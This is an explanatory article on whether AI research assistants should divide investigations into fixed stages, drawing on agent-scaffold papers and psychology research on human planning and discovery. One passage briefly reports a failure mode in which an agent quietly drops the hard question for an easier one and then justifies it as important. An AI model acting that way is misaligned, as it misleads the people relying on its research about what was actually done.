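# Dividing Research into Fixed Stages for AI Assistants

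## What does it mean to divide research into stages?

An AI research assistant is software that carries out some or all of a scientific investigation for a person. It searches the literature, proposes explanations, writes and runs experiments, analyses the data and drafts a paper. Many of these assistants divide the work into a fixed series of stages, each ending in a specified result. Their developers usually argue that people solve hard problems this way and that smaller pieces are easier to get right. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

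### The parts of a research assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model produces an instruction for a tool (such as a search engine or a program that executes code), the tool's result is added to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The program that runs the loop, called the scaffold, sets the prompts, the tools, the memory and the order of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense, for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. Stages are nearly always part of the scaffold, so the same model can work in stages under one scaffold but not under another.

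A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the window of many leading models at about 256,000 tokens or more. The usable part is often smaller, because the quality of a model's reasoning declines as the text grows, well before the hard limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context rot. *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of research tasks for agents, reports the problem with GPT-5 in sessions of 12 to 24 hours. Beyond 150,000 tokens the agent recalled less and made more things up, although its window was 256,000. *ResearchGym* therefore had the agent write a summary at around 140,000 tokens, cleared the conversation, and restarted the agent from the original task and its summaries. It also tried 120,000 tokens, but this interrupted the agent too often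 and disrupted the work.

Passing results on through a written summary is called a handoff. A handoff happens whenever a scaffold clears the conversation, and usually between stages too. The next agent has to rediscover or do without whatever the note leaves out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a relay of agents linked by notes with an agent that kept its memory, and found that 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its history did not get through the note. A note can be bad because the writer understood the task but left something out, or because it had not yet worked out what mattered.

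A stage is one part of a research task, with its own input, output and place in an order. A milestone is the stated result that marks the stage as finished. A gate is a check, by a person or a program, that the work must pass before the next stage starts. For example, a doctoral student who hands in a chapter has reached a milestone. If the supervisor has to approve the chapter before the student may start the next one, that approval is a gate.

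### One question, handled three ways

Suppose someone trains a neural network to recognise ten kinds of object, then trains it on ten more, and finds that it now fails on the first ten. They ask an assistant why. Researchers call this failure catastrophic forgetting and are still studying it. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained an image-recognition network on ten such tasks in a row, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000.

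The simplest way to handle the request is with a single prompt. The model returns the textbook explanation that the network stores all its knowledge in one shared set of connection strengths, so training on a new task changes them and the old knowledge is lost. This takes almost no effort and may be right, but nobody has examined the network in question.

The second way is to run the request through five fixed stages, which might look like this:

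| Stage | Milestone | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Notes on the main papers about forgetting | Are there at least ten relevant papers? |
| Hypothesis | "Later training erases what the network learned from the first task" | Could an experiment show this to be false? |
| Experiment | Code that trains on each task in turn and records accuracy on the first | Did the code run without errors, more than once? |
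| Analysis | A graph and a verdict on the hypothesis | Do the numbers match the logs? |
| Write-up | A report | Does a result stand behind each claim? |

A research project can pass every stage and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its results. Suppose a network is trained on a second task and its accuracy on the first drops to zero. The analysis stage counts this as support for the hypothesis, and the report states that later training erased the first task. But accuracy would also be zero if the network had kept most of what it learned and its final layer could no longer read it out. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's accuracy at one moment in training doesn't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. In one of their experiments, a model's recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered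 while training continued on new facts alone. If the experiment stage had ended at the low point, its results would have wrongly suggested that the old facts were erased.

The third way is to let the agent plan as it goes. It may well begin with the same reading and the same experiment, and get the same result of zero. But its scaffold doesn't require analysis next, so it could instead run Trivedi and Melwani's test, which froze the network, replaced only the output layer, and trained the new layer on images from the first task. Accuracy recovered to 0.415, about three quarters of the original. The agent started out looking for what erased the knowledge, but now it has to find out what made the knowledge unreachable, which probably means searching the literature again with different terms.

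Even this result needs a further check. Features learned from one set of pictures help with others, so a new output layer would achieve some accuracy even on top of a network that had never seen the first task. The natural next step is to train such a network for comparison, which no one would have planned on the first day. The final answer may be mixed. In related experiments, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that realigning a network's internal features restored most of its performance on an old task but, under most training methods, not all of it, which suggests that some of what the network had learned was really lost.

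This doesn't show that the third way is better in general. A five-stage assistant might have caught the problem if its hypothesis gate had required two rival explanations and an experiment to distinguish between them. An agent left to itself might never think of the output-layer test, or might keep reading papers until it ran out of budget.

### Fixed staging and adaptive decomposition

The five-stage assistant uses fixed staging, in which the developer decides what each stage does and in what order before work begins. The planning agent uses adaptive decomposition, in which the agent divides the task as it works and changes the division as results come in. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction between "workflows", which follow code paths set by a developer, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process.

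*pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an assistant for machine-learning theory, uses "fixed" to describe only the route through the stages; the text that the models produce along the route differs from run to run. A fixed route can include loops. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts branches and retries as part of a fixed workflow if the developers wrote them in beforehand. If a failed experiment sends the five-stage assistant back to rewrite its code, the staging is still fixed. The staging is no longer fixed if a result can add a stage, remove one or change a stage's purpose.

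There are degrees in between, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts by when the plan may change. Some agents never revise it, some revise it only after a step fails, and some reconsider everything after each observation. A fourth kind keeps the high-level plan and works out the details of each part along the way. Staged research assistants are often of this fourth kind. For example, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has four set stages of experimentation and searches over many possible experiments within each.

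### Three claims that often travel together

The case for staging usually contains three claims:

- (a) People solve hard problems in stages with milestones.
- (b) Fixed staging lowers load and error for AI assistants.
- (c) It does so because it copies people.

Authors tend to move from describing how people do research to justifying a similar design for AI systems. Yamada and colleagues write that real experimentation "typically proceeds through distinct stages", and introduce their four stages as a way to emulate it. *COALESCE* (2025), on agents that outsource work to one another, says that splitting tasks for language models "mirrors human problem-solving". *Structure Liberates* (2026) calls the usual pipeline of planning, experiment, analysis and writing "analogous to human researchers". The comparison is harmless as motivation but weak as an argument, because resembling how people work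 does not show that a design works, and a design that does work may do so for unrelated reasons.

Even if (a) is false, (b) could be true. Good scientists might jump between activities, forming hypotheses in the middle of experiments and doing half their reading at the end, and the five-stage assistant could still make fewer mistakes than an unstaged one. Its experiment stage would start with a page of notes and a nearly empty context window, while the unstaged assistant would still have the full text of forty papers in its context. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, gives two more reasons. When a human designer supplies the list of subtasks, the model does not have to plan, which makes its results vary less. The designer can also build in checks against known weaknesses of models. All three reasons are about language models and would hold even if people never worked in stages.

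The reverse is just as possible. Suppose people do work in stages and do better for it. A scientist who finishes her reading and moves on to the experiment still remembers the reading, including a vague worry that accuracy might be the wrong thing to measure. An assistant moving between the same stages has only a summary. If the summary leaves out the worry, the assistant will measure accuracy in the experiment. Dividing the work would barely hurt the scientist's research but could keep the assistant from finding the answer, so (a) would be true and (b) false.

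Claim (c) is the strongest, since it requires both of the others to be true and also requires that the stages help because they resemble human work. To test this, one could give one assistant the five familiar stages and give another the same number of stages, gates and handoffs, but divide the work where no researcher would. If errors decrease equally for both, (b) could still be true but (c) would be false. If the familiar stages do better, some doubt would remain, because reading, hypothesis, experiment, analysis and write-up is roughly the order of a published paper, and language models have learned from a great many published papers. The stages might suit them because they match how scientists write, regardless of how scientists think.

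The word "load" in claim (b) also has two meanings. It can refer to the amount of text and instruction the model has to handle at once, or to the person's workload, the mental effort a task demands, which researchers often measure with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. Staging can lower the model's load while raising the person's, because someone who staffs all five gates in the table has five things to check.

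### Why open-ended research is the hard case

If the request were "make this network forget less" instead of "why does this network forget?", the assistant could score its work by the average accuracy over all ten tasks at the end of training, and anyone could check after each stage whether the score had gone up. The original question has no such score. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, define open-ended tasks as those with no objective measure of progress or of a result's value. They give the example of a researcher trying to explain a circuit inside a language model. A list of every weight and computation in the circuit would be accurate, but scientists would value it far less than an insight into how the circuit does its job.

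Without a score, a gate can mostly check only that something exists and has the right form. The literature gate in *ScientistOne* (2026) stops the run if fewer than five sufficiently relevant papers turn up. An example acceptance rule in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) requires at least two hypotheses to be falsifiable. In Yamada and colleagues' system, the last two experimental stages end when the computing budget runs out. These rules are sensible, but an assistant could satisfy all of them without getting any closer to understanding why the network forgets.

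The goal can also change during research. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes an ordinary task as five things supplied in advance, *Q = (P, R, G, T, V)*: the problem, the representation, the objective, the tools and the evaluator. It argues that in discovery, the problem, the representation and the evaluator may all have to change along the way. The forgetting example needed a new representation. Its *R* was accuracy on the first task, which is zero whether the knowledge was erased or hidden. Repeating the experiment would only produce more zeros. Telling the two apart requires a different measurement, but the five-stage assistant had chosen its measurement before it saw any results.

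Open-ended work is also hard for the agent that plans as it goes, because it has no score either and must decide at every turn whether a new direction is better than the old one. Du and Chung describe two ways this can go wrong. In judgment misalignment, the agent's sense of what is promising differs from that of researchers in the field. In the streetlight effect, the agent moves to an easier question and then justifies it as important. In this example, it might quietly drop "why" and chart how accuracy falls with each added task, which is easy to do and yields attractive graphs. A commitment made in advance offers some protection against that.

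Supporters of staging argue that small, separate tasks keep one error from spreading and give people places to step in (*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, 2026). Yang and colleagues instead see discovery as a loop in which an unexpected result must be able to change the plan, as do Zhang, Khan and colleagues in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025). Others want to keep the checks but let the agent choose the steps. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that first followed a sequence set by engineers and later chose its own path, under the same independent auditor. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), Feng and Liu propose that a person control the overall plan and revise it at each milestone, while the agent handles the detailed planning in between.

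## How do people solve hard problems?

Claim (a), that people solve hard problems in stages with milestones, combines three claims: that people break a problem into parts, settle the parts and their order before starting, and then keep to that order. An assistant with fixed staging does all three. Psychologists have good evidence that people break problems into parts, but much of what they have found about the order of the work is evidence against the other two claims.

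### Problem spaces and subgoals

Much of this research builds on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human thinking partly by writing programs that solved the same puzzles as people. In their account, someone working on a problem searches a problem space, which is all the states the problem can be in and the moves that lead from one state to another. Solving the problem means finding a path from the starting state to the goal.

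The Tower of Hanoi is a standard example. Three discs start on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The goal is to move them all to the rightmost peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the discs on each peg, so the space has 27 states. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

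A person could try moves at random, but Newell and Simon's early program, the General Problem Solver, used a method called means-ends analysis. As Simon explained in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), the program needed a test for the goal, terms for describing states, a set of moves with the conditions for making them, a list of possible differences between states, and a table linking each difference to the moves that reduce it. It compared the present state with the goal, picked a difference and looked up a move. If something blocked the move, clearing the obstacle became a subgoal. In the puzzle, this works as follows:

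1. The large disc is on the left peg and should be on the right. The obvious move is to carry it across, but two discs lie on top of it.
2. The subgoal is therefore to get those two onto the middle peg. This takes three moves: small disc right, medium disc to the middle, small disc on top of it.
3. The large disc moves to the right peg.
4. The medium disc should now follow, but the small one is in the way. The small disc goes left, the medium disc goes right, and the small disc joins it.

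The solver found these parts herself by comparing where the discs are with where they should be. Once she has solved the puzzle, though, she can write the parts down as a list, with a milestone after each, and the list will work every time. Fixed staging suits the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle never changes and somebody has already solved it.

### How people choose subgoals

It isn't obvious why anyone should bother with a subgoal when all that matters is reaching the goal. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people pick subgoals that make planning cheaper without making the result much worse. Suppose someone is in state *s* and thinks of heading for subgoal *z*. The value of doing so is

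*R_Alg(s, z) = Σ P_Alg(π, t | s, z) · [R(π) − t]*

Here π is a plan for getting from *s* to *z*, *t* is the time it takes to find that plan, and *P_Alg* is the probability that the person's search method produces that plan in that time. *R(π)* is the reward, which in this case is minus the length of the route. Summed over all plans and times, the formula gives the expected quality of the route minus the expected effort of finding it. The planner then chains subgoals together to get the highest total:

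*V(s) = max over z of [R_Alg(s, z) + V(z)]*

where *z* can be any available subgoal or the goal itself, and the value at the goal is zero. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest *V*, averaged over all the journeys the person might have to make.

A made-up example shows how planning through a halfway point reduces the search. A woman wants to walk to the post office, which is six steps away, and she can go three ways at each step. There are up to 3⁶ = 729 six-step routes to check. If she knows a café exactly halfway, she can plan a route to the café (27 possibilities) and another from there (27 more), for a total of 54. The walk is equally long either way, so if each step and each route checked takes one point off the plan's value, using the café raises the value from −6 − 729 = −735 to −6 − 54 = −60. Even a café off the direct route would be worth using. If going past it took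 eight steps, four on each side, she would check 81 + 81 = 162 routes and the value would be −8 − 162 = −170.

Whether splitting a problem into smaller pieces makes it easier depends on how one searches. On a simple grid with a single known destination, Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the computation needed for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which is likely to reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

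To see whether people choose subgoals this way, the researchers had participants learn a network of eight places, each shown as an icon. The 30 networks used were drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. The icons were arranged in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen didn't indicate distance in the network. During a journey, participants saw only the connections from their current place. After 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones, they answered questions such as which place they would set as a subgoal between two others. The analysis covered the 806 people who had learned to navigate reasonably well.

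Correa and colleagues' theory fitted the answers better than the other theories of what an ideal planner would do, provided it assumed a search that goes a little deeper on each pass. A simpler rule, betweenness centrality, fitted better still on all three kinds of question. It favours places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. The theory and the rule make similar predictions, so people may use something like centrality as a shortcut to the subgoals that save the most planning. How they would estimate centrality is an open question, because calculating it properly means finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

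Participants were told that setting subgoals might help, so the study shows where people put subgoals but not whether they would have used any unprompted. The link between their stated subgoals and the routes they took was also modest. Where several shortest routes existed, participants had taken one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes.

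Still, this is one of many such experiments. *Learning to Decompose*, a paper on subgoals in neural networks, lists earlier studies in which people used the structure of a task to simplify it, planned at several levels and showed consistent preferences among subgoals. It seems safe to accept that people decompose tasks.

People who break a problem into parts don't necessarily plan all the parts beforehand. Participants in Correa and colleagues' experiment slowed down when they reached their subgoals, which suggests that they were planning the next leg then. This is only a hint, since the experiment wasn't designed to measure response times. Their theory makes no prediction about when people plan. It also assumes that the planner knows the whole map, but someone asking why a neural network forgets doesn't have one.

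### Problems that take shape during the work

In his 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, Simon lists six conditions that people have proposed for calling a problem well structured, and shows that an architect's task of designing an original house meets essentially none of them.

| Condition | Tower of Hanoi | Designing a house |
|---|---|---|
| There is a definite test for a solution | All discs on the right-hand peg | No definite test at the start |
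| One problem space holds every state worth considering | 27 arrangements | No clear limit: domes, A-frames, even ice or camel hide |
| The space also holds every move worth considering | Move a top disc | New materials and methods keep turning up |
| Everything the solver learns fits the space | Yes | An idea can come from outside it at any time |
| Predicted effects match real ones | Yes | Roofs leak and doors stick |
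| All this takes a practicable amount of work | Yes | Some information appears only after a long search |

Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. Even chess is ill-structured when taken as a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to work out. He wrote that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a solver. Much of the effort of solving a problem goes into this preparation.

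In Simon's account, the architect starts with the word "house", which brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind supports, a roof, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities bring to mind plumbing, heating and electricity. When she gets to the heating, she recalls that it has to hold the house at 70 degrees in the coldest weather she can expect. She didn't need that requirement earlier, and nobody had to write it down at the start. At any moment she is working on a small problem that is fairly well structured, while her memory, drawings and models keep changing the larger problem.

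So the architect does decompose the task, but she discovers the parts as she works and couldn't have listed them all in advance. Simon explains this by the limits of attention. A person can use only a little information at once but has an enormous amount in memory, so most of it goes unused until something brings it to mind.

He also warns that an architect who solves the parts one by one may neglect the connections between them, or undo an early solution because she has forgotten the reasons for it. A good order of work prevents some of this, and learning one is part of an architect's training. The order also affects the product, since starting with the facade leads to a different kind of house from starting with the rooms. Similarly, the five-stage assistant's early choice of accuracy as its measurement affected what it produced.

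Simon's account of ill-structured problem solving is more a theory than an observation. He imagined a plausible process for an architect without watching one at work, and supported it with a study of a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue and an official's description of how the British navy designed its battleships.

### Planning a day's errands

In *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) observed planning directly by asking people to think aloud while they planned a day of errands in an imaginary town. They collected thirty recordings from five people and printed one in full, from a college graduate. In the scenario, he is leaving a health club at 11:00 and has to collect his car by 5:30. He would also like to see a film, and he has more errands than he can expect to fit in.

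In one experiment, a man planning a day of errands sorted them into essential and optional, then immediately began looking for the nearest one. While looking, he noticed several errands in the southeast of the town and decided to head that way. Then he saw that the town's other cinema was next to the car park, so he moved the film to the end of the day. When the experimenter pointed out some shops he had missed, he switched to a plan with two halves, northwest first and southeast second. A more systematic planner would have grouped the errands by neighbourhood, ordered the neighbourhoods, ordered the errands within each, and finally chosen the streets.

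In the new plan he put the grocery near the beginning, then realised that he would be carrying vegetables around all day. Moving the grocery to the end left too little to do in the northwest, so he went back to the southeast plan. A shortcut then took him past the newsstand, so he added that errand, which he had classed as optional. Next he remembered the appliance store, far to the north, and set his overall plan aside to get there. In the end he fitted in everything on the list, but was annoyed to have 25 minutes left before the film.

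Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this opportunistic planning. At each moment the planner works on whatever part of the plan seems easiest to develop, and decisions about the details and the overall plan can change each other. In their model, many independent "specialists" post decisions on a shared blackboard, where other specialists can use them. They took the design from Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech.

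Five people are a small sample, and the researchers chose this recording because it illustrated their points well, although they describe it as representative of the thirty. One of the changes of plan also followed an interruption by the experimenter. Still, I find it hard to explain away that the planner changed his overall plan several times just from imagining himself carrying it out, while the town stayed the same and no results came in. A researcher also has real results to deal with, which can give further reasons to change the plan.

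People do plan before they act. This man had a complete timetable by the end, and he could have followed it, but he didn't produce it by working from the general to the particular or from morning to evening. Whether people can fix the order beforehand depends on the task. They can for errands on a known map, after a good deal of jumping about, but if Simon is right, they can't for an original house, because some of the parts don't exist yet. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth think that designing an experiment is also opportunistic, because the available apparatus can affect which variables a scientist chooses, which can in turn change the goal of the experiment. The developer of a staged assistant attempts something harder than any of these planners, since he fixes the order for questions that other people will ask later.

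### Discovery as a search in two spaces

The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied scientific discovery using a simple laboratory task. *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988) reports two studies of adults, and *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes them again, together with a study of children. Participants used a keypad to program a robot tank called BigTrak. They might enter "forward 5, left 7, fire 2", then press GO to make the tank carry out the commands. They learned what every key did except one, marked RPT, and then had to find out what that key did.

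RPT followed by a number *N* repeats the last *N* instructions once. After "forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2", for example, the tank fires and turns a second time. The main study had 20 undergraduates, all with some programming experience. Seventeen first assumed that the number was a count of repetitions, and nobody began with the right idea. Nineteen found the rule within the 45 minutes allowed, taking 19.8 minutes on average.

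In the textbook order, a scientist states a hypothesis, tests it and evaluates the result. The students often followed this order, but they ran 28% of their experiments without stating a hypothesis. Thirteen students, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Experimenters, tried several versions of the counting idea, gave up on it, and then varied the program and the number to see what would happen. They each ran about six of these experiments before one revealed the rule. The other seven, the Theorists, collected evidence until they could reject the counting idea altogether, worked out from memory what else the number might mean, and then tested that.

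Dunbar and Klahr conclude that discovery is a search in two spaces at once, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. A hypothesis can suggest an experiment, and an experiment can suggest a new hypothesis. An assistant that must have a hypothesis before it experiments could work like a Theorist, but not like an Experimenter, who can experiment without one.

The children show that running the right experiment isn't enough. Of 22 children aged 8 to 11, only two found the rule, although 14 were certain that they had. As with the adults, 17% of their experiments were of the most informative kind. But they interpreted the results in terms of counting and changed only the details of that idea, deciding, for instance, that the key repeated the program *N* − 1 times or half of *N* times. Gates that check whether the program ran and whether the hypothesis fits the latest result would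 have let many of these children through.

BigTrak is much simpler than a research project, since it has a correct answer that a student can find in a morning. Scientists may also have to change what they measure and what kind of experiment they run. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) therefore adds two spaces, one of ways to represent the data and one of experimental paradigms. Trivedi and Melwani moved to a different kind of experiment when they ran the output-layer test on the forgetful network.

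### What scientists do with surprises

Dunbar later spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories to see how professionals do it. For *How scientists think*, he recorded each laboratory's weekly meetings, where members presented their latest work, and interviewed the presenters before and after. With his student Lisa Baker, he analysed four meetings of one laboratory in detail. The scientists reported on 70 experimental conditions. They got the result they expected in 22 and an unexpected result in 18. In the other 30, they had made no prediction and wanted to see what would happen.

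These proportions may not be typical, because Dunbar and Baker picked a laboratory that had plenty of expected and unexpected findings. The difference in reactions is more informative, with the unexpected findings leading to 176 exchanges between the people in the room and the expected ones to 23. Twelve of the 18 surprises led to new hypotheses. Early in a project, however, the scientists ignored surprises that conflicted only with an auxiliary assumption they had made to get an experiment working.

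Dunbar recorded one discovery that began with a surprising result. A postdoctoral researcher was studying two autoimmune diseases, one of the heart and one of the joints (Dunbar changed the names and details to keep the laboratory anonymous). He expected the immune cells that cause the heart disease to go to the heart and those that cause the joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. Until then, everyone had assumed that a single mechanism got the cells into an organ and started the disease there. By the end of the discussion, the group had replaced that single mechanism with two, applied the new model to a related human disease, and suggested further experiments.

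This meeting would count as analysis in a staged assistant, but it also produced the hypothesis and the next experiments. An assistant whose analysis stage only had to judge the original prediction would have reported that the prediction was false and moved on to the write-up.

Most of the evidence suggests that people don keep to a fixed order. The scientists Dunbar studied changed their plans when results surprised them. He had chosen their laboratories for their record of innovative work, and he had no comparison group of equally able scientists who stuck to their plans, so he can't show that changing course made them successful. Still, anyone who wants to copy how successful scientists work can hardly leave out changing plans after a surprising result.

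### Why research looks more orderly afterwards

One reason so many people describe such irregular work as a sequence is that scientists forget how the work went. Dunbar asked the postdoctoral researcher how he had made the discovery after a week, and again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies that had come up in the meeting, or that the group had worked out the explanation together. Dunbar adds that many important steps in a discovery never get into laboratory notebooks either.

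Published papers make the process look even neater. In a 1963 talk called "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?", the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the standard form of a paper misrepresents the thinking behind it. A developer who reads papers or interviews scientists to learn how research proceeds will therefore tend to get a more orderly sequence than the one that took place.

A theory of research can be tidied in the same way. *Structure Liberates* uses Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's 2005 model of sensemaking, the process by which people build an explanation from scattered evidence. The paper describes this process as iterative, but turns it into "an ordered sequence of eight stages" for a language model to write out.

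### A rough order at a coarse scale

Defenders of stages can reasonably reply that a project has a rough order overall, even if scientists sometimes return to earlier stages. People read before they write up, and they can't analyse data they don't have. Deadlines and research funding impose some order too.

Simon's own example supports the use of fixed stages, since it describes a staged process, with a gate at the end, that produced battleships. The naval chiefs first set the speed, armour and range they wanted. The director of construction drew up provisional schemes with estimates of size and cost, and the chiefs agreed on one. Then came the approximate shape of the hull, the engines and guns, the torpedoes and electrical systems, and later the boats, the wireless and the navigation equipment. The completed design went to the Board for approval. About fourteen departments took part, and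 Simon was struck by how well structured each one's work appeared.

The model that Dunbar and Klahr drew from the BigTrak studies also has a simple top level of three repeated steps: find a hypothesis, test it, and evaluate the evidence. The lower levels are more complicated, with people running experiments to come up with a new kind of hypothesis, to fill in the details of one they have, or to test a complete one. In this model, a student who runs experiments without a hypothesis is still on the first step.

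Some evidence even suggests that a compulsory stage helps. In the second adult study, ten students had to list all the ways the RPT key might work before they could touch it. Half of them listed the correct rule. All ten then solved the problem, in an average of 6.2 minutes and 5.7 experiments, while the students in the main study had taken 19.8 minutes and about 15 experiments. This wasn't a controlled comparison. The groups were small, the 6.2 minutes seem to leave out the time spent on the list, and the wording of the questions implied that the key might work in many different ways. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that people can benefit from a step they wouldn't have taken on their own.

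In the same study, the five students who had not listed the correct rule found it later, from their experiments. If the experimenters had imposed a strict gate, closing the list and allowing only tests of what was on it, those five would have failed. The navy also allowed late changes. Near the end of the design, the departments usually discovered that their requirements overlapped and could not all be met, so they met at a round table and changed parts of the ship they had already agreed on.

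In each of these cases, people followed a rough order but could reopen earlier decisions when later work gave them a reason to. A staged assistant would have the cycle in Dunbar and Klahr's model if it could loop from analysis back to hypothesis. It is harder to build in a return to a decision that no stage includes, such as what to measure.

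## Do set milestones help human researchers?

In the BigTrak studies, the students who had to begin by listing possible rules solved the problem faster than those who could start as they liked. So people who don't naturally work in fixed stages might still do better when required to. A milestone with a date might stop them from putting work off, and a gate might end a hopeless project before it gets expensive.

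### Deadlines and delay

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) provided the best-known evidence for imposed milestones for more than twenty years. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026.

In the first of its two main studies, 99 professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines, and the other chose its own. In the second, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts, each with 100 errors. Twenty had to hand in one text a week, twenty set their own deadlines, and twenty had only the final date. The weekly group reportedly made 136.1 corrections on average, and the final-date group made 71.1.

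Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, concluded that someone had tampered with the proofreading data or made it up. Eighteen of the 20 people in the final-date group had a "twin" with the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found that someone had altered 13 of the 49 final grades in the class that chose its own deadlines, 12 of them in favour of spreading deadlines out. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he wasn't sure how this had happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

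The proofreading study had also failed to replicate. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) randomly assigned 124 people to the same three kinds of deadline, with similar texts and double the pay. Many never finished. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the most work, but still only 52% of its texts. The differences between groups in work submitted, errors found, days late and earnings were no bigger than chance would produce. For errors found, the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 0.18, and the threshold for significance was about 3.07.

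This rules out an effect close to the size of the original, but not a small benefit. Hyndman and Bisin had based their sample size on the original data, which showed an implausibly large effect.

Two other experiments are no more encouraging. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019), many students chose to set themselves deadlines, but deadlines didn't raise the share of tasks completed. In a 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, which Bisin and Hyndman summarise, participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only the final target succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log around 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. One likely reason is that students with weekly targets couldn't make up for a bad week later.

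People seem to want deadlines. In the replication, about nine in ten of those who could set their own did so. Intermediate deadlines led people to submit work earlier but didn't improve it. However, all of these tasks were routine, and a deadline fixes only when something is due. These experiments didn't test the effect of fixing what is due and what has to come first, as a research assistant's stages do.

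### Gates in product development

Companies have more experience with that kind of milestone. Robert Cooper's Stage-Gate system, which firms have used for over forty years, divides the development of a new product into stages such as scoping the idea, building a business case, developing the product, testing it and launching it. Before each stage, the team presents agreed results to senior managers, who compare them with their criteria and then approve the next stage, cancel the project, put it on hold or send it back for more work. Because the managers release money one stage at a time, they can drop a weak product before the expensive stages.

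Set milestones can hold a team to criteria that no longer make sense. For example, a firm might approve a new battery for electric cars because it promises longer range. During development, the team might learn that the battery's real advantage is working in extreme cold, which would suit different customers. If the next milestone still requires longer range, the team has good reason to keep working on range.

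Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, found this pattern in a survey of 120 projects that used the system. Projects were less flexible when managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria. Teams on inflexible projects learned less, especially when the surrounding technology was changing quickly, and novel products sold worse as a result. Conditional approval, a looser kind of gate that others had recommended, didn't reduce the harm.

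This is a survey, so it can't establish that the strict gates caused the trouble. Managers may be stricter with projects that already worry them. All 120 projects had some kind of gate, so the results only compare strict gates with looser ones, and a project with no gates might have done worse than either. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 automotive engineering managers, was more favourable. It found that firms that adapted the process became more efficient without giving up much novelty. *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch*, a study of 211 businesses, reports "a lack of hard evidence" about which way of governing projects works best.

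Cooper has loosened the system over the years. By 2008, it allowed activities to overlap and teams to manage some gates themselves (Cooper, 2008). *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) argues that AI has shortened development so much that many companies' decision systems are now too slow, and that firms should aim to learn as fast as possible rather than to make perfect investment decisions.

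### Long funding and short grants

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ended. It worked, and when he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

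One winner's story is little evidence of how everyone else who ignored their reviewers fared. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) makes a broader comparison between two ways of funding scientists. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years and paid for a particular project whose results were specified in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, instead appointed scientists, usually for five years at first, and let them change direction whenever they liked.

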